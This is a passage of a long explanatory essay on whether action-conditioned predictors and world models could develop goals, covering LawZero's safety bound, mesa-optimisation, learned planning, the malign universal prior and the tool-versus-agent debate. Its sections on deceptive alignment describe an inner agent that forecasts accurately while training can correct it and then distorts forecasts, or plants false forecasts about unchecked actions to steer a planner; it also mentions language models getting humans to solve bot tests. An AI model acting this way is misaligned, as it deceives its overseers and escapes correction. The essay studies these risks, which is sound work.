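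P_n itself is invariant under the reshuffle σ. P_n(σy | σx) equals the joint prior probability of σy, σx and D_n, divided by the joint prior probability of σx and D_n. The reshuffle does not change D_n, because the data are in the past, and it preserves all prior probabilities, so the fraction equals P_n(y | x).

### A random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate invariance with a marker that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right along a line at each tick. The predictor publishes a probability that the next step will be to the right, and the actual probability equals the published one, except that it never goes below 1/4 or above 3/4. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its claim that every forecast in this range is self-consistent requires this version.) Forecasts of 1/4 and 3/4 are equally accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker by choosing between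 them.

The relevant reshuffle is a mirror image. It turns every future step right into a step left, every position z into −z, and every published forecast q into 1 − q. It preserves the prior because the example assumes that all forecasts are equally likely beforehand. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

Let b(z) = Q(right | z) − 1/2 be the predictor's bias to the right at position z. The equation becomes b(−z) = −b(z), so b is an odd function and b(0) = 0.

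The table gives the published probability of a step to the right for three predictors that steer. A predictor is invariant only if its forecasts at z and −z add up to 1.

| Position | Steers to 3 | Steers to 0 | Steers to the nearer of 3 and −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| −1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Invariant? | no | yes | yes |

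The predictor that steers to 3 fails because its forecasts at 1 and −1 add up to 3/2. To pass, it would have to push left at −1 as hard as it pushes right at 1, so it could not draw the marker to 3 from both positions. Steering to 0 passes because 0 is its own mirror image, a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The predictor in the last column also passes, although it steers at every position except 0, because invariance only stops it from favouring 3 over −3.

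More symmetry gives more protection. For example, if the marker moves round a ring from a random starting point, an invariant predictor cannot steer it to any particular position, because all positions are equivalent.

Real environments have less symmetry. If past data show a charging point at position 8 in the corridor, a simple mirror image can no longer swap 8 with 2, because the data distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues concede that invariance does not constrain anything the past determines, and that they have not analysed how many useful symmetries a realistic world contains. The goals that worry people, such as gaining computing power or avoiding shutdown, involve outcomes that past data clearly distinguish from their opposites. To exclude these goals, LawZero may have to rely more on the plain-language rule against rewarding consequences. The paper argues that an objective that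 broke this rule would also break the formal condition, but it leaves the exact relation between the two to future work.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, and the paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. The theorem assumes a guardrail against a harmful event, H, which the designers specify. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses Q to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of H (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of H) compared with giving no answer. It withholds the answer if the estimated increase reaches a set limit.

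A predictor counts as dangerous if, despite the guardrail, deploying it raises the log-odds of H by more than a separate limit for the whole deployment. This increase is measured under P_n, so a hazard that does not show up in the data does not count. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio said the guarantee covers harm that an AI does of its own accord, not harm by people who misuse it.

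The theorem states that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two factors, sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step. Write P_t for probabilities at training step t and P_start for probabilities before training. Adding over all bands B gives

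P_t(dangerous) = Σ P_t(dangerous | B) × P_t(B)

≤ Σ C_bad × P_start(dangerous | B) × P_t(B)

≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ P_t(B) = C_bad × R_shell

The last step holds because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. If at most one predictor in a million in each band is dangerous at the start, and training raises that fraction at most tenfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 100,000.

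Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In his 2025 talk, Bengio compared this to the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player must make about 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. He proposes scoring agency by the logarithm of such a number, which here comes to about 660 bits.

The July paper gives a similar calculation for a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in total, and that 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error. If the errors were independent, a fraction 10^−20000 of these predictors would make all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

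They expect C_bad to be small because no training signal favours dangerous predictors. Training would concentrate on such predictors only if they happened to be linked with something it does favour, such as coherence or fit to the data.

### What the bound leaves unproved

The theorem is simple algebra once one assumes a limit on C_bad, and nobody has measured either factor. A finite limit is easy to find, since a fraction of one in a million can grow at most a millionfold. But if C_bad is a million, the bound is 1 and rules out nothing, so the theorem is useful only if C_bad is much smaller.

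Errors with a common cause are a problem for the sparsity argument. In the earlier corridor example, a faulty wheel sensor could make the predictor overstate every step to the right. Likewise, one flaw might make a chatbot's guardrail underrate harm in every slow, friendly conversation. If 1% of predictors had that flaw and it was enough to cause the harm, the fraction of dangerous predictors would be at least 1%, not 10^−20000.

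An appendix to the paper allows for this. For each band, it bounds the dangerous fraction by

exp(K + K_start + log N − d × Ψ)

The product d × Ψ measures how rare harmful coordination is. The number d is roughly how many questions the predictor can answer, and Ψ is a rate of rarity per question. N counts the patterns of error that could cause H, K_start allows for a lopsided starting network, and K allows for accidental clues during training. Bengio and colleagues expect d × Ψ to be much larger than the other terms, but they note that it can shrink drastically if harmful errors lie in directions where the network can vary widely with little effect on its training error.

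Rarity among random networks is also weaker evidence than the Go comparison suggests, because accurate predictors are extremely rare among random networks too, and training finds them by following the training signal. LawZero therefore also has to claim that nothing useful for prediction leads to danger. An inner optimiser that formed because it improved the forecasts could be an exception. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimiser would still have to produce coordinated errors about harm, which training penalises and which they expect to be rare.

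R_shell would be difficult to measure because random initialisation almost never yields a good predictor, so researchers cannot draw random networks and count the dangerous ones among those that predict well. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim would remain unproven if the search found none.

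The safety case also requires P_n to be safe behind its own guardrail, and a limit on each answer does not guarantee this. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and a hundred answers each raise the log-odds of H by 0.09. If the increases add up, they total 9, which multiplies the odds of H by about 8,000. The paper separately assumes that the whole sequence is safe, which a real design would have to establish.

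A weaker result holds even if C_bad is not small. With enough computing power, Q approaches P_n, and the system becomes as safe as P_n would be behind the same guardrail. This result does not cover predictors partway through training, which are the only kind anyone will have.

The data pipeline is also unfinished, because Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualisation but give no complete algorithm for it. They offer informal arguments for their assumption that statements in factual form will keep their intended meaning in fields with few direct measurements. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

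### Objections and replies

The theorem seems to have had no published response by early October 2026, so most available criticism concerns LawZero's earlier proposal. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system cannot learn causes without acting, because data alone may not show whether A causes B, B causes A or something else causes both. A commenter answered that causes usually come before effects and that people's causal language is usually right. The poster replied that such a system would only index existing knowledge and would not be a scientist.

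LawZero has not answered the post directly, but in its July paper, surrounding software can search databases and run simulations, and Q receives the results as context. The critic is right that passive recordings can mislead, as they did in the case of the operator who avoided wet floors, but the predictor does not have to take the actions itself. A coin decided every step in the coin-toss dataset, so a predictor that had never moved a robot could learn the true effect of a step from that data.

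The post also objects that honest answers can be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that includes building an agent to do it. LawZero's guardrail is supposed to withhold answers that would probably lead to harm, but LawZero's theorem does not cover misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

Another objection comes from research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a network to report everything it represents internally. A predictor might encode the fact that a plan is harmful and still predict that it is safe. LawZero partly answers this by requiring the Explainer to put its reasons into sentences and Q to assign those sentences consistent probabilities, so a false verdict needs a false argument that training also fails to remove. Bengio and colleagues concede that this check could miss knowledge that a network cannot put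 into words. They maintain that their bound does not require a full solution, because hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it produces coordinated errors.

### A robot that keeps learning

V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on fixed recordings and without rewards, which appears to satisfy the plain-language version of LawZero's requirement. The theorem still does not cover this predictor, because it also assumes training towards P_n and on questions about harm. On a strict reading of the requirement, developers would also have to choose the final version by its error on fixed data. If they kept whichever version made the robot succeed most often, they would be selecting a predictor for the consequences of its predictions.

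A predictor does not meet this requirement if it learns continuously from actions that its own forecasts guided. Bengio and colleagues state that training on such interaction and feedback falls outside the setting they analyse and brings back the pressure they want to exclude. This can happen even without an explicit reward because the measured error depends partly on what the forecasts caused, as with the robot trapped between 4 and 5.

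LawZero proposes learning in separate runs instead. A robot could work for a week with a frozen predictor while engineers record what happens. They would then add the records to the old dataset and train a new predictor on everything. The old data matters because its coin-toss records would help correct a trapped robot's error, and the robot's own records from that week would not.

Under this schedule, the old predictor's forecasts still influence the new predictor's data. But if those forecasts made the week unusually easy to predict, the new predictor would get the lower training error, and nobody would adjust the old one to make more weeks easy to predict. This separation weakens if engineers start each run from the previous predictor's parameters, because a forecast that prevents its own correction can then survive from one run to the next. As the runs get shorter, the procedure approaches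 continuous learning. The theorem assumes instead that training starts from a random network.

Learning in separate runs also makes a robot slower to adapt. If a wheel wears out, the frozen predictor will not reflect this until the next training run. Engineers can reduce the delay by including recent observations in the predictor's input. For example, the planner could request a prediction of where a step right leads, given that the wheels slipped on six of the last ten steps. Bengio and colleagues allow this because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

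Exploration would also have to come from outside the predictor, such as from the curiosity LeCun would build into the cost module. Fornasiere and colleagues say that when two theories fit the data equally well, Scientist AI averages over them and does not seek an experiment to decide between them. An engineer or a planner would have to send the robot right from position 5, and the predictor would learn the result in its next training run.

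## The view that goals can form inside an accurate predictor

LawZero's argument assumes that nothing that improves a network's forecasts also makes it dangerous. Researchers who think goals can form inside a predictor doubt this, because training scores a network's forecasts but not how the network reached them. If an internal process pursues a goal of its own and forecasts well, training will keep it.

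There are three proposed ways for goals to form inside an accurate predictor. The predictor might learn to search through possibilities because searching improves its forecasts. It might learn to represent the goals of the people it forecasts, and the machinery for doing so might then begin to direct the predictor's own outputs. Or an agent might form inside the predictor and forecast accurately only as a means to something else. These arguments are mostly theoretical, and most concern language models or idealised predictors, so some apply better than others to a network that forecasts the results of a robot's actions.

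### Search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how a system works rather than how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did all the searching.

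By this definition, LeCun's planner is an optimiser, because engineers wrote a search into it. An inner optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser, is a network in which training has produced a search that nobody wrote. Its target may differ from the training objective. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, a maze-solving network may learn to search for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it encounters a blue door.

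Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues expect varied tasks to favour internal search. In their simplified model, training has a total effort P to spend, and there are N kinds of situation, each needing a different solution. The network does an amount of search x each time it runs, and building a network capable of that search costs f(x) of the training effort. The effort that goes into each situation is then

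(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide the effort left after building search into the network among all N kinds of situation, while the network can apply its whole search to the one in front of it. Suppose each unit of search takes ten units of training effort to build. Adding a unit then removes 10/N units of tuning per situation, so it improves performance overall once there are more than ten kinds of situation. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

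Search can also be a compact way to store a complicated skill. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for finding paths, so a training process that favours simple networks might produce the general method even if training uses only one maze.

Neither consideration applies much to simple physics. In the toy model, each situation needs its own solution, but the corridor predictor uses the same rule, s + 1, for a step right from every position except the end wall. A cup falls the same way in every kitchen, so adding kitchens to the training data hardly increases N.

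Long forecasts give a predictor more reason to search. Suppose it has to forecast where twenty objects will be fifty steps after a robot arm sweeps across a table. It cannot follow every object in equal detail, and ignoring an early collision will spoil the rest of the forecast. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that any competent predictor probably has to optimise how it uses its limited resources, which would make it an inner optimiser to some extent. The paper also suggests that developers may still be able to keep that search aimed at accuracy.

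Even so, a predictor can contain a search without having a goal in the relevant sense, which is choosing its output for the sake of an outcome. A chain hung between two hooks settles into the shape with the lowest energy, and a network could forecast that shape by trying candidates and keeping the best. The network would then be an optimiser, but it would score each candidate by the chain's energy and not by what would happen if someone read the forecast. Someone who found a search inside a predictor would therefore still have to find out what it was scoring.

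Practical obstacles can also keep a network from learning to search. Training usually changes a network in small steps, each of which reduces the error, and a partly formed search algorithm may not reduce it. The network also needs enough computation for each forecast. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues expect memory that lasts from one step to the next to make search more likely, and penalties on running time to make it less likely. A long internal search would have done little to reduce V-JEPA 2-AC's training error, because that error covered forecasts only one or two steps ahead.

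The 2019 paper itself suggests a reason to worry less about designs such as LeCun's. If engineers supply a strong search, the learned part has less need to develop one. The paper considers a system that combines a hard-coded search with a model trained to predict the objective. Training would favour accurate predictions from that model, even where an inaccurate one would have led to better behaviour. The system could still be unsafe in unfamiliar situations, where the training data may not determine what the model predicts.

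An action-conditioned predictor should be less likely to develop this kind of inner search than a plain sequence predictor. A network that forecasts robot video without being given the actions has to predict what the operator will do next, which may require something like planning. An action-conditioned predictor doesn't need to do this because the actions are part of its input. The planner may query it with actions that no operator would try, but the same physics usually governs those too.

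### Evidence of learned planning

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have found planning that nobody programmed. Their clearest examples come from networks that choose moves.

Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines this network with a programmed search through possible moves, but the researchers tested the network alone, picking a move in a single pass. They gave it puzzles and replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a slightly altered position. Its choice depended heavily on activity at the square it would move a piece to on its following turn. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a simple classifier could predict that later move from the network's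 activity with 92% accuracy.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas Bush and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to a full search in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. The network had no separate world model or programmed planner. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read, for each square, the network's predicted direction of movement and of any box push. The classifiers showed routes forming over successive internal steps, apparently growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers altered the network's activity to encode a different route, its behaviour changed to match.

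These results weaken the objection that training could never produce a search algorithm through small steps. But both networks were trained by reinforcement learning. The Sokoban network was rewarded for solving puzzles, and Leela's network learned from games it played against itself, partly by matching the moves its programmed search favored. Neither result shows that a network trained only to predict the consequences of actions would learn to plan, let alone develop a goal.

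By early October 2026, no published study seems to have looked for goals inside an action-conditioned world model. Such a search would be harder than the work on chess and Sokoban networks, where researchers knew the network's goal and could look for the moves that led to it. A hidden goal in a predictor could concern anything the network represents, and its designers would have no list of candidates to test.

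### Goals of the people in the forecast

To forecast traffic well, a self-driving car's predictor must represent what other drivers want. A driver who slows down beside an exit, for example, probably wants to leave the road. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues suggest that predicting people might require the network to contain something like human judgement, including motives for choosing one thing over another. A network that can reason about how people pursue goals might be able to use the same mechanisms to pursue a goal itself.

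Suppose the corridor robot shares its corridor with a person who is going either to position 2 or to position 9. The two destinations are equally likely at first, and the person steps towards the right one 90% of the time. The predictor sees two steps to the right, from 4 to 6. The odds in favour of 9 are now 0.9² to 0.1², or 81 to 1. Writing g for the destination, the forecast for the next step is

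p(right) = p(g = 9) × 0.9 + p(g = 2) × 0.1

= 81/82 × 0.9 + 1/82 × 0.1 ≈ 0.89

Both goals in this calculation belong to the person. The predictor uses them to work out where the person will go, but does not choose its forecast to get anyone to position 9. If the person turns round, the weight moves to position 2 and the forecast changes with it. A goal of the predictor's own would instead shift its forecasts in the same direction whoever was in the corridor.

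The same distinction applies to a long forecast. If the robot blocks the way, an accurate forecast may show the person waiting, asking it to move and finally squeezing past. The model can predict this goal-seeking behavior without having a goal itself. In a more extreme example from Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, a pure predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, but it might forecast that event if it were predicting an agent that would do it.

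*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) provides evidence of this separation in a network trained only to predict. Karvonen trained a small language model to predict the next character in records of human chess games, and it learned to represent the board and estimate the players' skill. Adding a pattern for high skill to the model's internal activity increased its win rate by up to 2.6 times. The model had been playing below its ability, as one would expect if it was forecasting particular players' moves rather than trying to win. However, the model predicts a sequence of moves and does not forecast the results of actions supplied from outside.

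Separating prediction from action protects users of language models less than it might seem. When a language model predicts what a fraudster would write, it produces a fraudulent message that someone may act on. A robot's predictor, by contrast, only returns a predicted state. If it forecasts that a driver will cut in, a planner can use the forecast to slow down before that happens.

A simulated agent could still cause trouble if training reuses the machinery that simulates it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues note that a good predictor of humans must contain machinery for long-term planning, since humans plan, and that training might make this machinery part of how the model chooses its own outputs. They think this is especially likely if developers add reinforcement learning later. Under prediction training alone, a change that made the model pursue one person's goal while forecasting someone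 else would usually make its forecasts worse, so training would tend to remove it.

The other way is for the simulated agent to realise that it is in a forecast and act to influence whoever reads it. This would take a very detailed simulation. A car's predictor can forecast the next few seconds from a driver's speed, likely route and caution, without a copy of the driver's mind. The concern is more serious when the predictor has to forecast other advanced AI systems. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat forecasting such systems as a major danger of predictive models.

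Conditioning on actions removes most of the need to model whoever controls the robot, though not all of it, as the example of the operator who avoided wet floors showed. But it makes predicting everyone else in the scene harder. The predictor has to forecast how a pedestrian would respond to each thing the car might do, which requires a better model of the pedestrian than forecasting what usually happens. This added difficulty is greater for a car in a busy street, with dozens of people to model, than for a robot arm alone at a table, with almost nobody to model.

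### An agent that predicts well for its own ends

An inner agent whose goal differs from its trainers' could also forecast accurately during training to keep training from changing that goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

In their example, trainers want an agent on a small grid to reach corner A, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B. It plays five rounds, and training can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B for the remaining rounds, it reaches B three times. A predictor that behaved this way would forecast accurately while training could still correct it, then distort its forecasts after engineers had frozen its parameters.

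The paper lists three conditions for such a strategy:

- The inner agent's goal must extend beyond the current training step.
- It must know that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is.
- It must expect the threat of modification to end.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues think a lasting goal is most plausible where good performance requires it, for example where an agent's actions have permanent consequences across rounds of training. Training a predictor on fixed data does little to produce such a goal, because its forecasts do not affect the next example.

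Some predictors can learn about their own training more easily than others. The paper gives the example of a system that forecasts technology shares, which might also learn about its own circumstances from its data on AI companies. Language models are trained on papers about language models, while V-JEPA 2-AC's robot recordings mostly show an arm moving objects. A general world model that learned from text as well as video would have much more information about its own training.

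Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues add that prediction is an unusually simple goal, which weakens the case for expecting deception. Suppose developers train a network to satisfy human preferences. A network that really has this goal must store a complicated description of what people want, or at least of where to find it. A deceptive network could store a simpler long-term goal and work out what its trainers want when it needs to, so it may have an advantage if training favours simple networks. A predictor, however, already needs a detailed model of the world, and the goal "match the next observation" adds very little to it, so a deceptive version would be little or no simpler.

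One complication they mention is that a predictor must also represent how the world produces its data. They call this its camera, even when the data are text. A web scraper is a complicated camera, with odd cases such as duplicated or faked pages, and a deceptive goal might be simpler than a full description of the camera. They recommend collecting data as simply as possible. A robot with a fixed camera and joint sensors comes close to this.

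They consider prediction the easiest case they know of for getting a capable network to adopt the goal its trainers intended, but they don't consider the problem solved. For instance, a network might learn to maximise its accuracy over a long period instead of on each forecast, and accept a poor forecast now to make later ones easier. LawZero replies that harmful coordinated errors are rare, but this reply is weaker if the network contains a strategic inner agent, because a single goal could coordinate all the errors.

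### The universal prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a stranger argument in his 2016 post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* It concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, gives each program p that prints a sequence x a weight that halves with every extra bit of length |p|:

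M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

A program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. After seeing 0101, the predictor compares M(01010) with M(01011) to decide whether 0 or 1 is more likely to come next.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) describes how an accurate predictor could contain agents with their own goals. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life might evolve in one of them. Its inhabitants might discover that their physics is simple enough to give their universe a noticeable weight in the prior. If they wanted to influence other universes, they could work out which data people there were predicting and display accurate predictions in some easily read part of their own universe. The program containing them would gain weight as the predictions came true, and they could then display a false prediction at an important moment.

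Xu estimates that a program for such a universe might need between 10 and 1,000 bytes. He bases the lower end on Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation that programmers have written in a handful of bytes. The observations that pick out one important decision made with the prior would contain about a million bytes, so the universe's program would be a small part of the total.

A natural objection is that a program which predicts honestly and then switches to lying must be longer than one which stays honest. Xu answers that the inhabitants choose to switch, just as they choose everything else they do, so the switch isn't written into the program and adds no length.

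In the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, the critic argues to Christiano that inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot know which part of it the program reads out, and that intelligence does not help someone guess a value they have no information about. Christiano replies that they could use many likely places at once. He adds that the honest explanation also needs a long description, because it has to pick out one particular camera on Earth from everything in our universe.

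*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a more basic difficulty. No computer program can calculate the universal prior exactly, so inhabitants of a program cannot exactly simulate anyone who uses the prior, and it is unclear what searching for its users would mean.

Cole Wyeth was sceptical of the argument but explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) why he came to take it more seriously. The ideal predictor does not expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it may give too much weight to bizarre explanations of why its data come from a robot's camera instead of the inside of a star. Wyeth notes that the argument still requires many things: the other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power and contain beings who care about influencing universes they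 can never visit. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

Christiano's scenario does not carry over directly to a robot's predictor, because a neural network does too little computation per forecast to simulate a universe, and training does not examine every program. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the reasoning does not depend on the universal prior, but anyone applying it in practice still has to explain how a trained network would come to contain such an agent.

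Commenters on Wyeth's post discuss a more realistic predictor that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. One points out that its total error has a limit, set by the length of the best efficient program. Another replies that this does not rule out a program with goals, because the program could predict well for years and save its errors for when they matter. Giving a probability of 1/1,000 to something that then happens adds about 10 bits to the total error, so a limit of 1,000 bits would allow about a hundred deliberate errors of that size.

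The same commenter notes that a program could also make false predictions about actions that nobody is likely to take. This matters more for action-conditioned predictors than for plain sequence predictors. A sequence predictor forecasts the next item, and the forecast can be checked when that item arrives. When V-JEPA 2-AC plans, it makes about 8,000 forecasts and the arm carries out one action, so almost none of the forecasts can be checked against a real result. If an inner agent wanted to keep the corridor robot away from position 2, it could forecast a collision for every step left, and the planner would never step left and reveal the error.

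Training on recordings of randomly chosen actions makes it harder for an inner agent to mislead a planner with false forecasts. About half the steps in the coin-toss dataset go left, so false forecasts about them would increase the training error. The inner agent would have to forecast those steps correctly during training and later recognise that a planner was using its forecasts. A predictor that receives only a position and an action cannot distinguish training from use by a planner, but one that receives full video and a long history might be able to.

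## The view that a predictor is one short step from an agent

Even if training never hides a goal in a predictor, a programmer can supply one from outside. People who hold the fourth view can agree with LeCun and LawZero that the predictor itself has no goals, but they think this settles little about safety, because it takes so little code to turn a predictor into a machine that pursues goals. The code, usually called a wrapper, is a loop around the predictor that runs a bare version of LeCun's planning cycle. It samples a few hundred sequences of actions, uses the predictor to forecast the result of each, scores the forecasts against the goal, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and repeats. A programmer could write this in about a dozen lines without changing the predictor's parameters.

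The scoring step specifies the goal, and it is not always easy to write. For a robot arm, a picture of the desired result may be enough. LawZero's predictor, Q, would make the step even easier, because it gives a probability for any statement. A user could write the goal as a sentence, G, and score each action a by Q(G | x, do(a)), the probability that G comes true in context x if someone takes that action. A predictor that can handle more kinds of question needs a simpler wrapper.

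### Asking what follows and asking what to do

"What follows from a?" takes one forecast. "Which a leads to G?" asks for

a* = argmax p(G | s, do(a))

where argmax means the action, or sequence of actions, that makes G most probable. Nobody can answer this without comparing actions, so the search is already part of the answer. A person can do the comparing, or a planner can. If engineers instead train a network to return a* directly, they have built a policy that takes a goal as input, even if they go on calling it a predictor.

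The search can also be much harder than the forecasting. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 sequences, and a computer that forecast a million per second would need about three million years to get through them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, made a similar point in 2012 with the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can predict exactly what a turn of the cube will do, but it took researchers 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A dozen lines of code will therefore turn a good predictor into an agent, but not necessarily a capable one.

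### The tool AI debate

Yudkowsky was replying to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) had accused the institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

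Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed dataset D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out A. If programmers can separate the two instructions, they can choose which version of the second to use. He thought that they could do this with nearly all modern software, and that advanced AI would probably work the same way.

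Karnofsky's argument and the fourth view both rest on the fact that one instruction separates a predictor from an agent. He found this reassuring because programmers can leave the dangerous instruction out, but his critics worry that anyone can add it.

Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do so would not apply the institute's safety theory either, and that the sensible precaution would then be security measures to keep people from launching unsafe agents.

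Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might be the best design but denied that it was a simple one. He argued that showing someone a plan is an action, because the program has to select what to say about a plan with thousands of parts. If it selects the explanation that will lead to the best outcome, it may select a false one. If engineers require plans that people can understand, they have to define understanding in code. A chess program's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions, and a user who cannot check the tree has to trust the program. He also doubted that software naturally waits for human approval, since cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders within microseconds without it.

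Most of these difficulties arise from the question "Which a leads to G?" Karnofsky's tool already contains a search, a parameter to maximise and a routine for explaining the result, all of which an action-conditioned predictor lacks. The predictor returns the state it expects to follow from an action someone else has specified, so it is further from being an agent than Google Maps is. Yudkowsky's objections start to apply once engineers add a planner, even if a person still has to approve every plan.

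### Pressure to finish the step

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will move from tool AIs to agents. One reason is economic. If human approval takes half the time of each decision, making the machine infinitely fast only doubles the speed of the process. People may also stop being useful for checking the machine's decisions. In a form of chess that pairs humans with programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

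Branwen also claims that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to gather and how long to think about each problem. The essay gives a short proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can act as a tool by declining to act, so the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, which the robot trapped in the corridor lacked. It also doesn't show that the choosing has to happen inside the predictor. LeCun's curiosity term, for example, is in the cost module.

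The economic forecast has held up well. In his April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that agents are what the world is demanding and building. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, also says that companies build agents because it makes business sense. It adds that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples are language models that found unexpected ways to complete tasks, such as getting a human to solve a test meant to keep out bots. These examples are weaker evidence about a network trained only to reduce prediction error.

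A tool might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* imagines someone asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the tool, which may be unusually good at getting things done, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could recommend this without wanting anything, simply because it is the correct answer. But the recommendation answers a request for a plan, and a predictor that only forecasts the results of actions it is given would never produce it.

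Another forum post, *LLMs as a planning overhang*, raises the concern that planning tools, though mostly harmless themselves, will speed up later agents. It suggests possibly developing agents sooner and planning tools more slowly, so that the first powerful agents have less to draw on. This makes sense only if agents will be built anyway, and it could bring forward the danger it is meant to reduce.

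### How search turns ordinary errors into odd behaviour

A predictor with no goal can still make a machine behave as though it had a strange one. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all truly worth 0. The predictor's estimate of each contains an independent error from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and higher values are better. Let Φ(m) be the chance that one estimate falls below m. The chance that all of them do is

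Φ(m)^1000

This equals one half when Φ(m) is about 0.9993, so m is about 3.2. The best-looking plan therefore appears to be worth about 3.2, even though the predictor is not biased towards any plan and the planner has gained nothing. With 10 plans, the best-looking one appears to be worth about 1.5 on average, and with a million, about 4.9.

Searching over uncertain estimates can still be worthwhile. If the plans' true values also varied with a standard deviation of 1, the winner among 1,000 would have an estimated value of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. The user would get less than expected but still do better than with a random plan.

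The robot behaves oddly because prediction errors are larger for unfamiliar actions. Suppose 900 of the plans are ordinary and truly worth 1, with errors of standard deviation 0.1. The other 100 are strange and truly worth 0, with errors of standard deviation 1. The best ordinary plan looks worth about 1.3 and the best strange one about 2.5, so the planner picks a strange plan almost every time, and an observer might wonder what goal the robot was pursuing.

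In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in published world models. One test used DINO-WM on Wall, a simulated task in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner searched the same way as V-JEPA 2-AC's, with 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers carried out the current plan from the start to see whether it worked.

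The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% after 30, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. The planner found a working plan at some point in the search for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures to a labelling mistake. The training data recorded the agent's position as moving only half as far as it did in the video frames. The model learned to predict that an action moves the agent half as far as it really does, though its ordinary test error looked normal. The planner then chose actions that were too large. The table shows the final plan's success on Wall with several remedies.

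| Remedy | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Penalise plans on which five predictors disagree | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
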